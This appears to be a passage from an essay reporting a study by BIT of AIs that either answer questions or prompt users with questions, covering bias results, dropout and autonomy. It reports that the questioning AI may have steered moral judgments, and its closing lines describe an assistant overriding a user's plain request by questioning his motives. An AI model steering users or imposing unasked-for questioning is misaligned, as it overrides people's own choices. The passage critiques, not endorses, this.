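
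The AI that asked questions didn't significantly reduce any of these four biases. Its only clear effect was on answers to a moral dilemma. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to save the five. Among people who considered the diversion case first, those who used this AI gave more similar answers to the two cases. BIT suggests that the questions made them notice what the cases had in common. Other questions might have drawn their attention to the differences, so this AI may have steered people too.

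When BIT took the AI away and gave participants two new problems, those who had used either version were no less biased than those who had used neither. A few minutes of questions apparently didn't teach them to reason better.

All of these results are shaky, because 94% of the participants without AI finished, but only 70% of those with the compulsory answers and 65% of those with the compulsory questions did. BIT calculates that some of the effects could shrink or even reverse if the people who left differed enough from those who stayed.

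BIT measured bias, not autonomy. Sunstein's concern with correcting biases favours the AI that gave answers, at least when they were right, while Mill's concern with exercising judgment favours the one that asked questions. Which is better probably depends on what the person asks. The number of births in America doesn't depend on anybody's values, so a person who is told the figure loses no control over her life. Whether Martin should spend his Tuesdays at the club depends mostly on what he cares about, so a good question leaves more of the decision to him. But he should also be able to decline the question. If he has chosen the concierge and asks only when the club closes, an assistant that asks what he hopes to get out of the evening is overriding his choice, in a small way, for his own good.
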